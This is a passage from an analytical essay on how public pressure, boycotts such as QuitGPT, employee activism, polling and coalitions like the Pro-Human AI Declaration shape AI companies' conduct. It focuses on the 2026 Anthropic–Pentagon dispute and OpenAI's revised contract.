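A government that runs the AI its citizens rely on could slant the answers, read their questions or deny computing time to its critics. Private companies can do some of this too, but they don't have a government's power to arrest people. Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling computing power can threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls and putting legal safeguards on any controls that are adopted.

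Publishing the training data and code, as Apertus's developers did, lets outsiders look for political bias, though they may not find it. The House chairs worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and the same could be true of a model from any government. An independent board with long-term funding would also help, because ministers could not threaten to cut next year's budget if the model embarrassed them.

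Open weights protect most reliably against snooping, since people can run a small model on their own computers, where nobody else sees their questions. But once weights are published, they can't be recalled. A public provider that keeps its model on its own servers can stop a dangerous use, though it has to see at least some of what users do to notice it. The choice can depend on the model. A weak model that translates letters or explains tax forms is safe enough to publish, while one that can break into banks is not, even if keeping it on the provider's servers means users have to trust the people who run it.

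## Can public pressure push companies toward good uses of AI?

Even if governments build some AI of their own, most people will keep using systems from private companies. They can influence those companies by choosing where to spend their money, refusing to work on certain projects, or voting.

### Why ask for something good?

Most campaigns about AI companies tell them what to stop doing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, think campaigns should also tell them what to do. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), they accept that AI is doing a lot of harm, from deepfakes to the exploitation of people who label data. But they worry that scientists who see only the harm will treat AI as a lost cause and leave the decisions to others. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement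 by nearly three to one.

Their model is climate campaigning, where many people argue that the public needs to see a path to a good outcome as well as warnings. They want scientists to champion uses such as translation for neglected sign languages and African languages, tools that help politicians take in the views of many constituents, and protein structure prediction. They also ask scientists to reform the industry, document harmful uses, use AI to help the communities they serve, and prepare universities and democratic bodies for disruption.

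A company can satisfy a demand to stop something by doing nothing, so campaigners who want a product built, such as a sign-language translator, have a practical reason to make positive demands too. A useful demand would name the product, set a standard (for example, that Deaf users rate it good enough for a doctor's appointment) and specify who checks that the product meets it.

Readers of the essay raised some fair objections. One called it a request for rose-coloured glasses, arguing that AI is moving income from workers to owners. Another pointed to research suggesting that language models serve minority languages badly, which undercuts one of the essay's examples. A third wrote that good outcomes take effort and sacrifice while bad ones do not, though that is an argument for campaigning. A bigger problem is that Schneier and Sanders give no example of public demand making a company build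 something good. Many of their examples come from researchers and national laboratories, who had their own reasons to do the work.

### What can a company lose or gain?

| Source of pressure | What the company can lose | What it can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Subscriptions, advertising income, reputation | Rivals' customers |
| Employees | Scarce skills, and secrecy about disputed projects | Easier hiring |
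| Investors | Money for computing power | A higher share price |
| Public buyers | Contracts, and sometimes business with other government suppliers | Large, steady orders |
| Voters | Permission to build data centres or sell a product | Favourable laws and subsidies |

A business customer has far more influence over an AI company than an individual subscriber. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot pays $240 a year, so about 830,000 such subscribers would have to cancel for a year to cost a company $200 million, the maximum value of the Pentagon contract at the centre of the dispute described below. More than 11,900 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, according to figures from its share prospectus in 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). Each pays at least as much as 417 individual subscribers, so a hospital chain or university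 that attaches conditions to its purchase could matter more than a fairly large petition.

Investors may push against caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. A shareholder who cares only about returns might therefore want the company to say less about safety. They should also worry about an accident that leads to lawsuits, but that cost is less certain and may come much later.

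Voters have the most power in principle, because companies can refuse a petition but must obey the law. Voters can also block projects directly, as they did with data centres in November's local ballot measures.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

The largest recent test of customer pressure began as a protest about political donations. In early February 2026, a loose coalition of activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, they acted after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. OpenAI says its employees' political donations are personal. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police,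 screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

QuitGPT explained on its website why it targeted OpenAI when people had complaints about all the AI companies. It said that ChatGPT was the biggest chatbot, but that its lead was fragile and OpenAI was losing much more money than it earned. It also argued that making an example of OpenAI would make other chief executives think twice about allying themselves with Trump. Some evidence supported the claim that ChatGPT's lead was fragile. Financial News (2026) reported an estimate that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, before the boycott started.

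Then a separate dispute gave the campaign a much bigger audience. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only company of its kind with approval for classified systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, gives the order of events up to March 1, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the revision that followed:

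1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes", and threatened to end its contract and label it a national security risk.
2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He would not drop the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
3. On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.
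4. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply the Pentagon's classified network instead. He maintained that the deal had the same core safeguards Anthropic had wanted.
5. Over the weekend, people shared guides to deleting ChatGPT and moving to Claude, which became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.
6. On Monday, March 2, Altman announced changes to the contract and admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

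So the government, as a buyer, punished Anthropic for the same limits that some customers rewarded. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the lost $200 million contract was worth roughly a day's revenue by then. The supply-chain label was more threatening because it could also drive away other military contractors.

### How many people switched?

The best figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, to nearly four times the previous day's number.

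Sensor Tower compared this with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous 30 days. That average probably mixes large rises and falls in uninstalls. A number that rises by 50 percent and then falls by a third ends where it started, yet its average daily change is about 8 percent. Uninstalls can't have grown steadily by 9 percent a day, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold over the 30 days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* mistakenly called the figure the app's average daily churn, but if 9 percent of users left every day, ChatGPT would lose about 94 percent of them in a month.

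I would put more weight on a less dramatic figure.

From February 28 to March 3, average daily uninstalls were about three times as high as in the 30 days before. Sensor Tower published only percentages, which don't show how many people uninstalled.

Its other US estimates show the change from one day to the next:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads, Friday, February 27 | +14% | +37% |
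| Downloads, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday, March 1 | −5% | +8% |

On Monday, Claude passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. But some of ChatGPT's weekend drop in users was probably normal, since its US daily users were only 2 percent lower than a week earlier, and its worldwide users rose 3 percent on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times larger than Claude's, so if Claude had grown by a quarter entirely by taking users from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.4 percent of its users.

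The campaign's own totals are much larger but much less reliable. QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-February, 1.5 million by March 5 and later more than 2.5 million. Everything-PR (2026) attributes the first and last figures to the organisers. The website's counter included people who had only shared the campaign on social media. Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC* reported just over 17,000 sign-ups when the site claimed 700,000 commitments, and found no independent proof of mass cancellations. Even 2.5 million people would be less than 0.3 percent of the 900 million who used ChatGPT each week.

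It is unknown whether the people who switched to Claude kept using it. Sensor Tower's figures stop on March 3, and Anthropic's later growth can't show whether they did, because the company also released better models and sold far more to businesses.

### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes wording from before and after the revision:

| Subject | Original contract | After March 2 |
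| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Explicitly covered |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Pentagon affirmed that they would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | No change |

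The addition about bought data closed a gap in the original wording, which named only private information. Axios pointed out that this could have left the Pentagon free to analyse location or browsing records from data brokers. Outsiders could look for such gaps and object to particular words because OpenAI had published the relevant clauses.

Other gaps may remain. Tyson Brody, a political researcher quoted by TechSpot, noticed that the new text forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. The government might still collect Americans' data and call it incidental. The limit on weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those policies as they stood at signing, and that its models run only in the cloud, which in its view rules out fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also has staff with security clearances involved and can end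 the contract if the government breaks it. The public can check little of this because the work is classified.

The revision did nothing about the donations or ICE's hiring tool, which were the reasons people had started QuitGPT.

### Did customers cause the change?

Public criticism very probably led to the revision. Axios' sources said Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal after widespread backlash, and Altman admitted the announcement had been a mistake. It is much harder to tell whose criticism mattered. The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees were publicly questioning the deal while users were cancelling. Journalists and civil liberties advocates were also criticizing its wording.

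Lost revenue alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI agreed to the changes, because it did so within three days, before it could have known how many subscribers would stay away. Fear of lasting damage to its reputation, or of losing staff, fits the timing better. The concession was also easy to make. The Pentagon maintained that it had never wanted to spy on Americans, so it could accept a clause against doing so without giving up anything it admitted to wanting. A demand to cancel the contract would have been a harder test of public pressure.

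The link between QuitGPT and the switching is weaker still. The campaign had been running for about three weeks when uninstalls jumped the day after the Pentagon deal, so news of the contract was the likely trigger, although QuitGPT may have given angry users a slogan and instructions. A general drop in demand for chatbots can't explain ChatGPT's losses, since downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, went up.

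Claude's rise had other causes too. The app had ranked 124th among US iPhone apps on January 28, according to Sensor Tower, and had already climbed a long way after Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let people import their chatbot's memory from a rival, which made switching easier whatever they thought about the Pentagon.

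### When do boycotts work?

OpenAI's response fits earlier research on boycotts fairly well. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found they were more likely to succeed when they got a lot of media attention and when the company's sales or reputation had already been declining. OpenAI met both conditions in March 2026, when the dispute was front-page news and its market share was falling.

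Such a shift may not last. In 2020, the head of Goya Foods praised Trump, which led to calls for a boycott and a "buycott" by people who wanted to support the company. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent but that the gain disappeared within three weeks. Claude's new users may have been more loyal, because switching chatbots takes more effort than switching food brands. But the Goya case is a good reason not to treat a few days of downloads as a permanent change.

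Rutger Bregman, a historian who supported QuitGPT, compared it with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, but QuitGPT had much less leverage. Black passengers made up about three-quarters of Montgomery's bus riders and stayed off the buses for more than a year, and it still took a court ruling to end bus segregation there.

### Employees had more power, at least before 2020

Employees can hurt a company more than customers can because they are harder to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes much of employees' success in pressuring companies in the 2010s to the scarcity of people who could build AI. Even specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company that drove them away would struggle to find others. AI researchers also shared a professional culture and broadly agreed on what they wanted, which helped.

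The best-known case is Project Maven, an American military AI programme. In March 2018, the public learned that Google was working on it. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Google's employees got their company to leave a military project, whereas OpenAI's critics in 2026 got better wording in a contract that went ahead.

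Academics also had a success that April. Fifty researchers promised not to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott was tiny, but each signatory could withhold collaboration that the university wanted.

These victories were hard to extend. Months after the Maven letter, Google employees discovered Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and had to organise again. Two of them called opposing one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Protests against technology companies' work for the immigration authorities had less clear results. In 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the pledge not to build AI for weapons.

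A company's refusal also does little to prevent a harmful use if another company will do the work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after Google left, and it replaced Anthropic within hours. Pressure can keep one company out of a project, but stopping the project usually requires persuading every capable supplier, or the buyer.

AI employees still organise. By late July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs.

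Other employees leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September when he resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A resignation can attract more attention than an internal complaint, but it also removes a critic from the company. Employees may also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the coding, because programmers may no longer be as scarce as they were when Belfield wrote.

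### Whom should people reward?

People who moved to Claude in March wanted to reward Anthropic for being careful. But in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, many of them prominent, declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using safety as a brand while racing to build AI that improves itself.

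In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) listed the organisers' charges against Anthropic: it warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is especially awkward for the people who switched, because Anthropic dropped those commitments in the same month that it took its stand against the Pentagon.

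The signatories include people who would disagree about almost any positive demand, such as the leaders of PauseAI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon. Bregman also signed, nine months after urging people to leave ChatGPT. These positions can be consistent, since someone can think OpenAI deserves a boycott without thinking its rival deserves praise.

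City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported Anthropic's defence of its record, which came in September, before the statement. A spokesperson argued that the world would benefit if AI companies had a lawful, verifiable way to agree on the pace of releases. On this view, a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful ones. Anthropic can also point to its refusal to give way to the Pentagon and its funding of Public First's campaign for stronger safeguards.

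Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, doesn't think this is enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the conditions that seem to make it necessary. That is a fair standard for judging Anthropic, and it means considering what the company does to bring about a general slowdown as well as how it tests its own models.

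The statement is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but singles out Anthropic for the gap between its image and its conduct. A company that never promised to be careful would escape that criticism even if it behaved worse. If campaigners punish only broken promises, companies will learn to promise less. They can reduce this problem by holding every company to the same published standard, including companies that promise nothing.

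*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, while the statement passed 1,000 signatures within a week. This is weak evidence that investors ignore safety, because Anthropic set the price on the day the statement came out, and investors had already asked for almost seven times as many shares as were on offer.

### How companies can win praise by appearance

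Customers rarely see how a company tests its models, so they judge by what it announces. Some of the praise for Anthropic in March seems to have rested on a misunderstanding. Even Sensor Tower said the company had declined to partner with the Pentagon, when Anthropic had already worked on classified systems and was willing to continue within its limits. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, blamed Anthropic for years of hype that had persuaded the military to trust unreliable AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has accused the company of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" while paying too little attention to present harms.

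The incentive is easy to describe. Suppose real safety work costs a company C, while only looking safe costs c, and both win the same praise. If outsiders expose a fake with probability d, and exposure costs the company L, then real work is the cheaper choice only when

d × L > C − c

If real work costs a company $50 million, merely appearing to do it costs $5 million, and being exposed would cost another $100 million, the real work is the less expensive choice only when the chance of exposure is above 45 percent. Outside testing, whistleblowers and published contracts raise that chance. Better publicity for good companies does not, and it may lower the chance if it makes praise easier to win without evidence. Campaigners who want to reward good conduct therefore have a strong reason to support the disclosure rules that advocates of control propose.

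People can also respond to particular actions instead of whole companies. Someone could praise Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance, criticise it for dropping its pause commitments, and ask OpenAI to match the better policy. Subscribers can't make these distinctions with their money, so a person who moved to Claude because of the Pentagon dispute also helped pay for the race that the November signatories condemned. A large buyer, such as a city or hospital, can write a specific condition into its contract, like an independent test or a translation service for patients, and withhold payment until the company delivers.

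## Why is it hard to get the public to act together on AI?

Most people have influence only if many others act too, whereas a hospital can pressure an AI company on its own by writing a condition into their contract. Few people have acted so far, although most Americans say they are worried. Even if all of the roughly 71,000 signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* came from American adults who think AI is developing too fast, they would represent only about one in 2,400 of the adults who hold that view.

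It is tempting to conclude that people do not really care. But a group can fail to act even when every member cares.

### Why a million people may do nothing

The economist Mancur Olson explained one reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a *collective action problem*, a group would gain from acting together, but each member gains by leaving the work to others.

Suppose a million people would each gain $100 if Congress passed a certain AI law. Writing to Congress costs each of them $5 worth of time, and each letter raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million. A letter is therefore worth $100 ÷ 1,000,000 to its writer, or a hundredth of a cent. If everyone thinks only of their own gain, nobody writes, and the group misses out on $100 million that it could have had for $5 million worth of time.

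Making it easier to act does not solve this. Signing Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by online video creators, requires little more than a name, an email address and a postcode. But even that takes far longer than a fiftieth of a second, which is all that a hundredth of a cent would pay for if someone's time is worth $18 an hour.

Now suppose that five companies would each lose $20 million if the law passed. The total at stake is again $100 million. If one company can lower the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points with $1 million of lobbying, it saves $2 million on average, so the lobbying pays even if the other four do nothing. Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter AI rules,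 fits this pattern well, since most of its money came from two investors and one married couple.

Olson's arithmetic is too pessimistic about people who care about others. Let p be the change in the odds from one person's act, b the benefit to each of N people, c the cost of acting, and α the value a person puts on a stranger's dollar compared with their own. Acting is worthwhile if

p × b × [1 + α(N − 1)] > c

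With the numbers above, anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about five cents (α > 0.05) should write the letter.

This helps explain why large movements exist, but it depends heavily on p, the chance that one letter changes the outcome. If that chance were one in a billion, which may be an overestimate for a treaty between the United States and China, the letter's expected benefit to the whole group would be 10 cents. Even a perfect altruist wouldn't write it unless the stakes were far higher than $100 each, as people who join groups such as PauseAI often think they are.

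Olson's solution was to give members something that outsiders don't get. Trade unions, for example, can offer legal help or insurance and use the dues to lobby for things that benefit everyone. A union that already has members for other reasons can campaign on AI without recruiting anybody, so existing organisations are valuable to AI campaigners.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

People also hold back because they don't want to act alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person will join a protest once a certain number of others have, and he called that number the person's threshold.

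In a hypothetical group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are protesting.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first protester would still start, but nobody would join, so the protest would end with one participant.

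A reporter would probably describe a furious public in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, even though the average threshold differs only between 49.5 and 49.51, which is too little for any survey to detect. An organiser could make the second protest grow by persuading any one more person to join early. With two people protesting, those with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow. This is a good argument for funding organisers, though a real organiser can't see anyone's threshold and may spend years persuading people whose example nobody follows.

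The model explains sudden movements better than it predicts them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises AI risk scenarios in which society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to mobilise, and others to mobilise against them, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of such AI. The jump in ChatGPT uninstalls in early 2026 was a small example of how fast behaviour can change. But a sudden movement can go the wrong way or fade quickly, so campaigners would be unwise to rely on one.

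### What the polls do and don't measure

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38 percent were very concerned.

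Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in every one. Opinion also seems to be getting more negative. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

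But many of these opinions are mixed. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 53 percent chose harm and 34 percent chose good. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that a majority called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. The questions differ, but someone who picks "harm" when forced to choose may not be angry enough to campaign.

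Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than much of the world. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A campaign for an international treaty therefore can't assume that people in every country want one equally.

#### Is AI a priority?

People can worry about AI without making it their top priority. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could rate any number of goals as important, and most also gave high importance to growing the economy and minimising environmental harm.

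Poll questions measure priorities better when they include a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people would support a new data centre in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. More people named electricity costs than job losses as their biggest concern.

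Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Slower development has downsides too, but people aren't billed for them directly. Support for safety rules might shrink if people had to give up an AI service they use every day.

#### What do people want done?

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four opinions about the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

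These results look very different from those of the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), in which 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Part of the gap comes from the subject, since superintelligence sounds more alarming than "powerful AI systems". The format probably matters too. The poll offered pairs of opposing statements, so someone who would prefer a slowdown had to pick whichever was closer. The 69 percent therefore shouldn't all be counted as supporters of a ban.

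#### Why worried people stay at home

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is roughly right about one person's influence, but the same reasoning stops a million people like him from acting together.

Voting could be an easy way to act on AI, but many people trust neither party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". PauseAI says politicians are waiting for organised voters. If both are right, many voters and politicians who would like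 to act are waiting for each other.

Growing partisanship could end this wait in one party but make broad action harder. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. A Democratic politician can now expect more reward for taking up the issue, but a Republican may start to see it as the other party's cause.

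### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

People who work on present harms, such as biased decisions by AI, have often complained that warnings about extinction distract the public. If they are right, a coalition that talks about both will weaken itself.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not change them to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

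The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more overall. Quinnipiac found something similar in 2026, when 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

This is good evidence that a campaigner can mention extinction without making people forget about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about organising, because the experiments measured worry after a brief exposure to a few headlines and can't show which message would get someone to a meeting. Even if supporters can worry about several things at once, a movement has limited money and staff and may have to choose which bill to work on first.

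### Why "stop" is easier to rally round than "build this"

People can oppose the same thing for different reasons. If a company wants to build a data centre, one neighbour might object to the noise, another to the water use and a third to the effect on electricity bills. All three would be satisfied if the council refused permission.

Now suppose the same neighbours want their town to benefit from AI. One wants a tutor for the school, another a diagnostic tool for the clinic, and the third a translation service for council meetings. They have to choose before they can ask for anything. Nearly everyone supports "good AI" in general, but people may disagree about whether a particular use is good. A teacher, for example, could see the tutor as a first step toward replacing teachers.

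The gains from a beneficial use of AI are often spread thinly. A translation service might be worth $20 a year to each of a million people. That is $20 million a year in total, but hardly anyone would spend an evening campaigning for their share. Someone who expects to lose their job to the service has far more reason to campaign against it. Psychologists have also found that people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, so opponents would be more motivated even if both sides had the same amount at stake.

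Campaigns to support beneficial AI also lack an obvious moment of victory. Campaigners for a ban can organise around a vote in a legislature, and opponents of a data centre can put the date of its permit hearing on a leaflet. A campaign to get hospitals to use better AI has to persuade hundreds of separate budget holders, so its volunteers may never know whether they have won, or whom to blame if they haven't.

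#### When hope does mobilise people

These obstacles are serious, but mass campaigns for a new technology have succeeded. In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt founded an organisation to fight polio. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send their dimes to the White House, and millions of coins arrived. The campaign became known as the March of Dimes, and it later paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and a huge trial of it in 1954.

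The March of Dimes avoided most of the problems above. Donors agreed that a vaccine would be good, parents had a lot to lose from polio, and everyone could tell when the vaccine had arrived. A dime was a small enough donation that giving could be a habit or a social event. AIDS activists in the late 1980s had some of the same advantages when they demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Many of them would die without new treatments, so nobody had to persuade them that acting was worth their time.

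The public also has hopes for AI that its supporters can build on. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and in the Politico poll more people supported a local data centre than opposed one, as long as the poll didn't mention their bills. A small but visible cost outweighed that support, as it may also have done in November's local votes on data centres. A company that wants local support probably has to make the benefits as visible as the cost.

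Advocates of support should therefore find people who already have a strong interest in one product, such as Deaf people who want sign-language translation, and help them demand it, rather than ask the general public to back beneficial AI. This means giving up on one big movement, but several small ones may get more products built.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt at a broad coalition began in January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people together in a New Orleans hotel. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, supporters of Donald Trump, and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president.

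The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that companies tended to dominate the discussion at other conferences because of their size and money. The institute had tried the opposite approach in 2017, when it published 23 principles for beneficial AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the principles, which urged developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. All three went on to lead companies that compete to build the most powerful AI, so endorsements from industry may mean little. But without companies, nobody at the conference could promise to build anything.

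The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March. It contains 33 principles under five themes:

| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches for powerful AI; the same conditional ban as in the *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies; broad sharing of AI's benefits |
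| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts; labels on content that people could mistake for human work |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

The preamble has a positive vision, in which trustworthy AI tools "amplify rather than diminish human potential", but the principles are mostly bans and duties, and nine begin with "No". The principle closest to the support strategy, "Genuine Value Creation", calls for AI development to prioritise solving real problems, without specifying which problems or who should pay. So even people who met to describe a better path found it much easier to agree on what to rule out than on what to support.

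#### How deep does the agreement go?

Every principle in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had the approval of at least 94 percent of the people at the meeting. That is high for such a mixed group, but the organisers had chosen the guests, and the coalition had worked on the text in earlier workshops. The declaration is also easy to sign, since signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles and need not accept every one.

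One supporter of the declaration, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American federation of unions, added its own statement that work must be central to any debate about AI policy. It called for stronger collective bargaining and for workers to have a say in AI research. A business-friendly conservative might sign the declaration but reject most of that statement. The coalition can probably stay united on chatbots that exploit children, but a bill on union rights would strain it more.

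The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists 908 people and 313 organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division, signed too, although the drafters had kept the industry out.

The general public can sign through the campaign group Ekō. One version of its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, set a target of one million people. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) aims for the largest public campaign on AI in history and says the signatures will give "brave lawmakers a political mandate". By September, a Scripps News headline, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), put support far higher than the list of named signatories. Such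 totals mean little unless it is clear what they count. A union can endorse a declaration on behalf of members who have never heard of it and may not be willing to do anything.

#### What has the declaration changed?

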